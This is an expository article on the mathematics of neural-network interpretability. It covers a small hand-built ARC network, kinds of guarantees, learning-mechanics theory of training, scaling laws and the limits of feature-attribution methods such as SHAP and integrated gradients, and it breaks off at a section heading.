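# Mathematical explanations of neural networks: what they show and what they can guarantee

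## Why a network whose every number is visible is still called a black box

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by fitting the function to examples, and such networks now recognise faces, translate text and write software. Interpretability is the study of how they arrive at their outputs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes it as methods that help people understand why a model produced a given output. Mathematicians in the field want to establish what such an explanation consists of and what it can guarantee about untested inputs.

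A company's engineers can print every number in its neural network, even if the company keeps the network secret from outsiders. They still call it a black box, meaning that they can observe its outputs without understanding how it produces them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn that the developers do not understand how their own systems work. This difficulty disappears in a network small enough to work through with pencil and paper, so such a network can show where the difficulty comes from.

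### A network as a formula

The standard definition, as Kutyniok (2022) gives it in *The mathematics of artificial intelligence*, starts from a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by a weight, adds the products, subtracts a constant b (the bias) and applies a fixed function σ to the result:

σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − b)

The most common choice for σ, the activation function, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and a deep network is a chain of layers,

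Φ(x) = T_L(σ(T_{L−1}(… σ(T₁(x)) …)))

where each T is a set of weighted sums plus constants. Training fixes all the numbers in the Ts, and it is convenient to count the biases among the weights. The intermediate numbers that appear while the network processes one input are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay put.

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, a non-profit organisation that looks for formal explanations of network behaviour, has published a collection of very small networks, *AlgZoo*. One family has the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a sequence of two numbers, that is simply the smaller one. ARC's researchers worked out by hand ten weights that solve this case perfectly, using two ReLU neurons, p and q, and no biases. The network takes in the numbers one after the other. After the first number, x, the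 activations are

p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x)

and after the second number, y, they become

p′ = ReLU(−p + q + y), q′ = ReLU(p − q − y).

The score for the first position is p′ − q′, and the score for the second is q′ − p′. The network's answer is the position with the higher score.

If x = 3 and y = 5, then p = 3 and q = 0, so p′ = ReLU(−3 + 0 + 5) = 2 and q′ = ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the answer is the first position, which holds the 3. If x = −1 and y = −4, then p = 0 and q = 1, so p′ = 0 and q′ = 3. The scores are −3 and 3, so the answer is the second position, which holds the −4. Both answers are right, and a little algebra covers the infinitely many other inputs. For any x, p − q = x, so p′ = ReLU(y − x) and q′ = ReLU(x − y). The two scores are therefore y − x and x − y, and the first is higher exactly when x is the smaller number.

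Normally nobody chooses the weights by hand. The designer picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Kutyniok's basic version is the average squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps: for each weight w, the computer works out how fast the loss changes as w grows, and moves w the other way,

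w ← w − η · (∂loss/∂w)

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the whole network is Φ(x) = wx, and the only example has input 2 and right answer 6. Starting from w = 1, the output is 2, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16 and its slope is −16. A step with η = 0.1 takes w to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the loss to 0.64, and further steps bring w towards 3. Real training sets are so large that each step uses only a few examples drawn at random, a variant known as stochastic gradient descent.

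ARC also trained a network with the same ten-weight layout as the hand-built one. The trained network got roughly one pair in 13,000 wrong.

### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask how a network works may want to know which function it computes, why training produced that function, or how the weights compute it.

The hand-built network's function is easy to state because its scores are just y − x and x − y. A large network's weights also determine its function completely, and anyone with enough computing power can evaluate it at any input. But nobody has a usable summary of that function, one that would let them identify, for example, all the inputs that lead to a certain kind of output.

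Kutyniok divides the question about training into two research problems. One is why gradient descent usually reaches good weights, even though the loss, as a function of the weights, has many valleys where the descent could get stuck. The other is why a network that fits its training examples also does well on new ones. Answers to both would form a theory of training, which some now call "learning mechanics".

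Kutyniok treats explanation separately from both. In her account of explainability, she takes a network that has already been trained, assumes nothing is known about the training, and asks which features of the input are crucial for its decisions. Mechanistic interpretability has a more ambitious aim for the inside of the network, which OpenAI describes as completely reverse engineering its computations.

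One answer does not supply the others, as the ten-weight network shows. In particular, a complete description of the function does not determine the mechanism. A network that took in both numbers at once could compute y − x and x − y directly, with no ReLU neurons, and its outputs would match those of ARC's network on every input. But in ARC's network, the activations p and q hold the first number, split into a positive and a negative part, until the second arrives. The direct version has no such step. Even within one layout the weights are not unique, because doubling everything that flows into a ReLU neuron and halving everything that flows out of it leaves the function unchanged.

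The mechanism also doesn't explain the training. The hand-built weights have a full mechanical explanation but were never trained. Gradient descent, on the same layout, stopped at slightly different weights that sometimes give the wrong answer, and the algebra above doesn't explain why it stopped there. Conversely, ARC knows exactly how it trained the larger networks in its collection, but reports that it has failed to fully understand one of them after substantial effort.

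The universal approximation theorem states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, some network with a single hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output) approximates it as closely as desired. The theorem describes which functions networks can approximate, but it can't be used to find out which function a particular network computes. Kutyniok also points out that it gives no bound on the size of the network required.

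### What a guarantee covers and what it rests on

An explanation is more useful if it supports a guarantee, which is a statement about the network that holds over a specified set or distribution of inputs, with its assumptions and error stated. Guarantees can differ in scope (the inputs they cover) and in basis (the reason for believing them).

ARC's trained ten-weight network is useful for comparing scopes because its mistakes are well understood. When x and y are close, the difference between its two scores has the form ax − by, up to sign. Ideally a and b would be equal, but training left them equal only to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only when x and y are so close that the mismatch between a and b outweighs the difference between x and y.

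The narrowest guarantee covers one input. Running the network on the pair (3, 5) settles the answer only for that pair. A guarantee for a region covers every input inside it, such as all pairs of numbers between 1 and 2 that differ by at least 0.01. The mismatch can shift the comparison by about 2/2,048, or 0.001, which is too little to reverse it, so the network is right on all of these pairs, which are too many to test one at a time. A guarantee over a distribution gives the frequency of errors. If x and y are independent draws from the standard bell curve, the network is wrong about once in 13,000 pairs. The widest guarantee covers all inputs. The hand-built network always gives the smaller number, leaving aside ties and computer rounding, but the trained network does not.

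Proof is the strongest basis for a claim because it rules out every exception within its assumptions. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and counting outcomes. It takes little effort and requires no understanding of the network, but it measures rare events poorly. Somebody who tests the trained network on 1,000 random pairs has about a 93% chance of seeing no errors. The usual statistical conclusion from that result is that the error rate is probably below 0.3%, which is correct, but that limit is about forty times the actual rate. ARC calculated its figure from the weights and estimates that matching its precision by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

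Heuristic reasoning lies between the two. It starts from the structure of the network, as a proof does, but fills in missing steps with plausible assumptions, such as that two quantities vary independently. This gives an estimate without a strict bound. As a very crude example, ARC estimates the accuracy of a network that chooses among ten positions at 10% before looking at any of its weights.

A guarantee over a distribution no longer holds when the inputs come from a different one. If every pair came from the small region where the mismatch matters, the trained network would be wrong every time, even though none of its weights had changed. Explanations have the same weakness. The interpretability company Goodfire says in *Interpreting LM Parameters* that explanations built from activations make it hard to predict how a network's algorithm will perform on a distribution other than the one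 researchers studied it on.

This is also the difference between average-case and worst-case claims. Kutyniok measures a network f against the ideal function g by its risk,

R(f) = ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

taken over all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1. A network that is off by 1 on a millionth of that space and exact everywhere else has a risk of one in a million. Its worst-case error is still 1. Where inputs arrive by chance, the average may be all that matters. Where somebody can choose them, it offers little protection, and Kutyniok's example is the road sign on which a few stickers lead an autonomous vehicle to an entirely wrong decision. The distinction applies to methods as well. A method with a worst-case guarantee has to work for every network of a given kind, including contrived ones that no training run would ever produce, and so it can be out of reach even where something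 useful is possible for typical networks.

### How far capability has run ahead

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves the right statement, and had run the proof through several separately written checkers. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is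 not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

The proof carries the strongest kind of guarantee, but mathematicians have yet to explain its ideas. How Claude helped to find it is also unexplained, and that is a separate problem. Checking the proof requires no trust in Claude, but the check does not show how Claude's weights produced those steps or whether its next argument will be sound. The largest network that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

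Thomas Fel, who studies vision networks and was until this year a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, thinks "black box" is the wrong name for these networks. In *A Beautiful Puzzle*, an interview with Lang (2026), he proposed "glass box" instead: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." The description seems accurate, but the phrase already has another meaning. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, contrasts glass boxes with explainable algorithms, and a glass box in that sense is normally a model simple enough for people to follow directly, which Fel's networks are not. Fel would count it as success to derive from the trained weights a minimal, structured description of the computation that a researcher could inspect and criticise. The algebra for the ten-weight network is a description of that kind.

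One concern of the workshop *Foundations of Interpretability*, held by the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles from 31 August to 4 September 2026, was whether large networks allow anything similar. Its organisers were Been Kim of Google DeepMind, Marina Meila of the University of Waterloo, Alexander Oldenziel of the funding organisation Coefficient Giving and the mathematician Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. They wrote in their announcement that it remains unclear why or how neural networks work, and that many questions about their foundational theory and mathematical properties are unanswered. They invited work on the algorithmic structures that arise inside networks, the limits of interpretability and how to formalise the field's goals. They also warned that an explanation may only look right, since even an untrained network can yield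 visually compelling ones.

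## What the theory of training explains

The previous section did not explain why gradient descent stopped at slightly wrong weights in the ten-weight network. A theory of training would explain such results for networks in general. Mathematicians began with theorems about which functions a network can represent and when success on the training examples carries over to new inputs.

### What the older theorems settle

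The universal approximation theorem from the previous section, which *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the starting point of approximation theory, guarantees that a good enough network exists. With a single input, it is easy to write one down. The formula

0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·[ReLU(x − 0.1) + ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + ReLU(x − 0.9)]

uses ten neurons to join the points of the curve x² at 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 with straight lines. Between 0 and 1 it is never more than 0.0025 away from x², and more neurons would make the lines shorter and the error smaller.

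This construction becomes impractical with many inputs, since ten steps along each of 100 inputs make a grid of 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Extra layers can reduce the number of neurons needed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, David Rolnick and Max Tegmark proved that, for multiplying polynomials with 100 input variables, a network with 2¹⁰ (1,024) neurons in two layers can do the same task as a network with 2¹⁰⁰ neurons in one layer.

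None of this involves training. The weights 0.1 and 0.2 above were calculated from the slopes of a known curve, whereas gradient descent uses only examples. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the existence of excellent weights does not show whether gradient descent will reach them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats approximation as one part of the problem, alongside the two training problems described earlier: optimisation (reaching good weights) and generalisation (doing well on new inputs).

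Classical results on generalisation take roughly this form:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training examples + complexity of the class of functions + smaller terms

One common measure of complexity, Rademacher complexity, depends on how well the class can fit pure noise. Take n examples x₁, …, xₙ, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and look for the function h in the class that matches those labels best. The complexity is the average, over all coin tosses, of the best achievable value of

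(1/n)·(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)).

The average is 0 for a class with a single function. It is 1 for a class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce any labels, and the bound then places no limit on the error.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tried something very similar on real networks. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They kept the architecture, the step sizes and everything else the same. These are their results without any regularisation, meaning without the usual devices that discourage a network from memorising:

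| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

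This is a serious problem for any bound that depends only on the architecture and the training procedure, because such a bound has the same value for both Inception runs. With random labels the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large. With true labels the gap was about 14 points, so the bound is still correct but too loose to be useful. Regularisation doesn't solve the problem either, since two common regularisers raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a learning algorithm can generalise well without having a simple class of functions. Any explanation of the difference between the runs has to involve the labels, since nothing else changed.

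### The case for learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) that a theory of training is emerging, and proposed calling it "learning mechanics". They start from the fact that the architecture, the data, the loss and the rule for updating the weights are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight at every step. In their view, the obstacle is that billions of weights interact and the data are hard to describe simply.

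Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and Simon and colleagues want to do the same for networks. They look for laws about coarse statistics such as the loss, and they prefer accurate average-case predictions, which an experiment can refute, to rigorous worst-case bounds. The random-label experiment makes this preference reasonable, because a bound that must hold for every possible labelling will be loose for the labellings found in practice.

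They offer five lines of evidence:

1. Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks become simpler to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity.
3. Some large-scale measurements, above all the loss, follow simple empirical laws.
4. Theorists have begun to separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the step size.
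5. Different architectures trained on different data often behave alike.

### A training run solved exactly

The best-known solvable case is the deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no activation functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out how such a network learns. The smallest example is f(x) = abx, with two weights, and its task is to match the function sx. If the inputs have an average square of 1, half the average squared error is ½(s − ab)². Taking this as the loss and letting the steps of gradient descent become very small gives

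da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

The speed of each weight depends on the size of the other. It follows from these equations that a² − b² never changes, so weights that start equal stay equal. In that case the product u = ab obeys

du/dt = a·(db/dt) + b·(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Integrating gives the time that u needs to travel from its starting value u₀ to any later value:

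t = (1/2s) · ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

At the halfway point, u = s/2, this becomes t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, a target of s = 3 gives ln(2999)/6, or about 1.33, and a target of s = 1 gives ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. When the first product is halfway to 3, the second has only reached 0.014.

For a larger linear network with many inputs and outputs, Saxe and colleagues use the singular value decomposition to split the relation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the patterns, each pattern follows the equation above independently of the others. A network with patterns of strength 3 and 1 therefore learns in two stages. Its loss starts at about 5, drops to about 0.5 once it has learned the stronger pattern, stays near there for a while and then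 falls to zero.

The order of learning comes from having two layers. With a single weight, f(x) = wx, the equation is dw/dt = s − w, and a weight that starts at zero is halfway to its target at t = ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the value of s. Because wx and abx can represent exactly the same functions, the approximation theorem and any measure of the function class apply equally to both. Only a theory of training could have predicted that they learn differently.

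Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a task with 32 uncorrelated inputs, each paired with 1,000 features to predict. The derivation assumes that the initial weights line up with the patterns, but the networks started from small random weights, which do not. The predicted curves were still a reasonable approximation, both for linear networks and for networks with a smooth activation function, tanh. Saxe and colleagues also compared the predicted and simulated halfway times over 100 random starts to measure the delay caused by violating the assumptions. They warned that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

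### What happens when networks become very wide

Infinite width sounds like a complication, but it makes some calculations easier. Take many copies of the two-weight network, add them up and divide by the square root of their number:

f(x) = (1/√n) · (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) · x

Suppose n is 10,000 and every weight starts at +1 or −1, with equal signs in half of the pairs and opposite signs in the other half. The slope of f is then 0. To raise the slope to 1, gradient descent only needs to change each weight by about 0.5%, because so many weights contribute. In a wider network, each weight needs to change even less.

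When weights hardly move, a network f with weights θ stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Training a function that is linear in its weights is ordinary linear regression, which statisticians understand thoroughly. The product ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), called the neural tangent kernel, determines how far a training step on input x shifts the output at input x′. Theorists call this linear setting the lazy regime.

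When we divide by n instead of √n, the weights in equal-sign pairs have to grow by about 55% and the others shrink by about 36% to reach a slope of 1, no matter how wide the network is. The activations on a given input therefore change substantially in this setting, called the rich or feature-learning regime.

In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden neurons was trained to imitate one with three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered along the directions of those three neurons. When the multiplier was 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. The theory predicts this contrast. For the lazy regime, where weights barely move, theorists can also use the kernel and the data to calculate the average error on new inputs. Simon and colleagues report that the calculated errors closely match measured ones.

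The lazy regime has the best mathematics but is less realistic than the rich regime. A lazy network cannot develop new internal features, and calculations based on it often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. Theorists have solved special cases of the rich regime but have no unified framework for it. Many still assume that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

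### Laws that came from measurement

For large networks the most useful regularities came from experiments. A scaling law relates the final loss L to the size of the network, the amount of data or the amount of computation. For size N it has the form

L = C · N^(−α)

with constants C and α. If α were 0.1, making the network ten times larger would cut the loss by about 21%, whatever size one started from. On a graph with logarithmic axes the law is a straight line, so researchers can fit it to small networks and predict the loss of a larger one before training it. Simon and colleagues reproduce measurements by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) in which the loss followed such lines for size, data and computation.

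The measured exponents are still unexplained, but the two-weight example suggests how a power law might arise. Suppose a linear network has to learn patterns with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The time needed to learn the k-th pattern is roughly proportional to k, and the loss that remains after the first K patterns is about 1/(2K). Doubling the training time therefore roughly halves the loss, apart from a slowly varying logarithm. The network learns each pattern fairly abruptly, but the total loss declines smoothly. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* suggests that the smooth loss curves of real networks may also consist of many small jumps. It argues that correctly predicting an exponent would be strong evidence for a theory, because the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet do this reliably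 in realistic settings.

Theorists better understand a law about the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot further each time. The one-weight example in the previous section had curvature 8, so its step size of 0.1 was safe, but training would have diverged with any step size above 0.25. In experiments on three architectures, with every training example included in each step, Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that the largest curvature rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it, at each step size they tried. Later work explains that the curvature stops there because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Why the curvature rises remains unclear for realistic networks.

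### Settings that transfer from small networks to large ones

The step size η matters a great deal in practice, but testing many values on a very large network takes a lot of computation. Theory can show how to adjust a value tuned on a smaller network. In the wide network above, with its output divided by n, one step of gradient descent changes the slope u by about 2η(s − u)/n. If someone tunes η for 100 pairs of weights and reuses it for 10,000, learning will be a hundred times slower. Increasing η in proportion to n prevents this slowdown.

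Real networks need a more careful version of the same calculation. Theorists write the step size as η = η₀ · widthᶜ and work out which exponents c let the network keep learning features at infinite width. Under the resulting recipe, called the maximal update parameterization (μP), the best η₀ should be nearly the same for all sufficiently wide networks. Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this by training transformers, the architecture behind current language models, at several widths on Wikipedia text. The best step size fell as width increased under the usual recipe but stayed almost constant under μP, so developers could tune it on a narrow network and use the same setting on a wide one.

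This is probably the best practical argument for learning mechanics, but Simon and colleagues concede that infinite-width theory doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths. In *Quick paper review*, a critic of their paper adds that researchers can find such recipes by experiment or from toy models. The critic has also heard from engineers that the academic theories haven't been useful for large language models, and complains that the field mostly explains facts that experimenters already knew.

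### Whether such a theory is possible

Many researchers have given up on a theory of deep learning, and Simon and colleagues answer their main arguments. Some object that decades of work have failed. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are now cheap and plentiful, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. Others say that the solvable examples are far too primitive to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories can still help, as scaling laws and the transfer of step sizes do. Still others think the field mainly needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues largely agree, and want both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it.

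The most topical objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, and they argue that anyone who wants to oversee AI systems will need a theory that humans can read. They add that theory is already useful. The critic finds this their weakest answer, largely because of doubts that the existing work is as useful as they claim.

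### What remains inside the black box

Even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, much about how neural networks work would remain unexplained. The critic's main objection is that it offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned, and so cannot serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. This objection is fair for aggregate laws. ARC's trained ten-weight network is wrong on about one random pair in 13,000, always because the two numbers are nearly equal. A different network could handle near-ties perfectly and fail whenever both numbers are above about 2.4, with almost the same error rate. An auditor would want to know which network was in use, but a law that predicts the error rate cannot distinguish them.

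The difficulty remains even where the theory is exact. In the solution by Saxe and colleagues, the patterns can be divided among the hidden neurons in infinitely many ways. With patterns of strength 3 and 1 and two hidden neurons, each neuron might carry one pattern. If the starting weights are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron carries an equal mixture of both. The two networks give the same output on every input at every moment of training. The formula for u is also the same for both, so one has to look at the weights to find out what the first neuron does.

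Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they accept that their theory is too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. They hope it can explain how mechanisms form during training and clarify when the assumptions of interpretability hold, such as the assumption that a network's features correspond to directions in its activation space. Solvable models already exist for a few reverse-engineered algorithms, such as those for modular arithmetic.

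How far this can go depends partly on whether training on similar data usually leads to similar mechanisms. If it does, a theory might predict those mechanisms from the data. Under their fifth line of evidence, the similarity between networks, Simon and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In other experiments, the internal representations of language models grew more like those of vision models as the language models improved. The evidence is mixed, however, because the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

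Josh Batson, who studies the internal structure of language models at Anthropic, expects more irregularity. In *Interpretability*, a talk on 31 August, Batson (2026) compared untrained networks to physical systems, which random matrices and field theory can describe, and trained networks to biological systems, which are full of accidents of their history as well as robust structures. His team has traced some of these structures to specific vectors and matrices inside its models. He said the field lacks a strong theory of which aspects of the data, the model and the optimisation produce them. He proposed working on this gap through concrete open problems small enough for mathematical analysis and toy models.

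## Attribution: dividing an output among the inputs

A loan applicant turned down by a bank's neural network may want to know which parts of her application mattered. An attribution method takes a trained network and one input, and assigns each input feature a number meant to measure its share in the output. For images, the features are usually pixels, and the numbers form a picture called a saliency map.

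The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the slope of the output in each feature while the other features stay fixed. It describes only the effect of very small changes. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Many methods therefore compare the input with a baseline, a second input whose features count as absent. A black image is a common choice.

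### Two ways to share out a change

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to a network, start with every feature at its baseline value and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output at its own switch. This credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. With p features, the formula for feature j is

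φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

Here the sum covers every set S of features that excludes j, and f(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S switch before j. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies this rule to machine-learning models. It usually averages over many baselines from the training data and estimates the sum when there are too many sets to include them all.

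Integrated gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and adds up the slopes on the way:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree. For f = x₁·x₂² at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. It stays at 0 until both features have switched to 1, so whichever switches second gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of ½ and ½. Integrated gradients uses the straight line from the baseline to the input, along which both features equal α. The slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are then α² and 2α², and integrating them from α = 0 to 1 gives ⅓ and ⅔.

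### The axioms behind them

Both pairs of numbers add up to 1. This is the axiom of completeness:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − f(x′)

With many baselines, the average of f over them replaces f(x′). For integrated gradients, the axiom also requires f to be smooth enough along the line.

Under the strong form of the linearity axiom, the attributions for f + g are the attributions for f plus those for g. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) needs only a weak form, which requires that if f is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The sensitivity axiom requires an attribution of 0 for any feature that never affects the output, and the symmetry axiom requires equal attributions for two features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

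If features can only be on or off, these four axioms leave no choice but the Shapley value. It is easy to see why with two features. Any function that is 0 when both are off has the form

f = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₁x₂

By sensitivity and completeness, the first feature gets all of a and the second gets all of b. By symmetry and completeness, each feature gets half of c. Linearity means these parts add, so the attributions at (1, 1) must be a + c/2 and b + c/2.

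When features are continuous, more than one attribution method can satisfy the same four axioms. Integrated gradients does, but its answer for x₁·x₂² differs because it also uses values between off and on. Still, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that requiring completeness, sensitivity and linearity tends to produce similar attributions.

### What counts as absent

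The baseline affects the attributions as much as the formula does. Integrated gradients always assigns 0 to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets no credit, even if the network relies on that part of the image being dark.

Another problem for SHAP is how to fill in the features outside S. The marginal version draws them from the training data regardless of the values of the features in S, while the conditional version draws them given those values. Suppose two features are always equal, both 1 or both −1 with equal frequency, and the network computes f = x₁. At (1, 1) the marginal version gives attributions 1 and 0. The conditional version gives ½ and ½, crediting x₂ even though the network ignores it, because x₂ determines x₁. The marginal version avoids this, but only by running the network on inputs such as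 (1, −1) that never occur. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, most software uses the marginal version, which is also the version their results cover.

### The same shares for AND and OR

The AND of two switches is on when both are on, and the OR is on when at least one is. With 1 for on and 0 for off, AND is x₁x₂ and OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. In this example, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

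| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output from baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Output after switching off one input | 0 | 1 |

When two switches are turned on one at a time, the second gets all the credit for AND and the first gets all the credit for OR. Averaging over both orders gives each switch half the credit in either case. Following the straight line from both off to both on gives the same result, because the slope for each switch at a fraction α of the way along is α for AND and 1 − α for OR, and both average to 1/2.

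The attributions are a fair division in both cases, since the two inputs play identical roles. But a reader can't tell from the halves alone whether switching off one input would change the output. The gradient does distinguish the two functions here, but it isn't complete, because its entries add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, while the output changes by 1 in both cases.

### Why complete and linear methods can amount to guessing

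With a single input, completeness alone determines the attribution, which must equal the change in output from the baseline. Compare f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² at x = 1 with baseline 0. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives both an attribution of 1. But their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −2, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that increasing the input would increase the output. An attribution of zero doesn't imply that the input is irrelevant either, since x − x² has attribution 0 at x = 1 and slope −1.

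Bilodeau and colleagues turned this observation into a general theorem. They consider a user who wants to know how the output depends on feature j near its present value, within a distance δ. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and has to choose between them from the attributions alone. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The feature varies continuously, and the baseline has some weight outside the region of interest. A black image or an ordinary training set normally meets this condition.
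2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave as either hypothesis requires inside the region and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this one.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution, so the user cannot tell them apart from it. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and the region of interest 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the region, one model is x and the other is 2 − x, so the first rises, the second falls, and both equal 1 at the input. Suppose both models have the value −4 at 0 and follow straight lines from there to the edge of the region. By completeness, both get the attribution 1 − (−4) = 5. If their value at 0 is 6 instead, both get −5. Any attribution is compatible with either behaviour, because the function can take any values between the region and the baseline. Linearity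 extends the argument to networks with more inputs, since adding functions of the other features leaves this attribution unchanged.

A user who sees the number 5 has to treat both models alike. If the user answers "rising" with probability 90%, the answer is right 90% of the time for the first model and 10% of the time for the second. In the language of hypothesis tests, specificity is the worst-case chance of being right when the first hypothesis holds, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its attributions,

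specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the network and tosses a coin, biased or not, achieves equality.

The theorem applies to two practical tasks. One is algorithmic recourse, which means working out whether a person should raise or lower a feature, such as the loan applicant's income, to get a better decision. The other is spurious-feature detection, which means checking whether the output depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values could not establish this conclusion, but not that the conclusion was false.

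For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient answers such questions, but SHAP and integrated gradients still fail in the worst case because they depend on the function's behaviour at the baseline, far from the input.

### Whether the failures happen in practice

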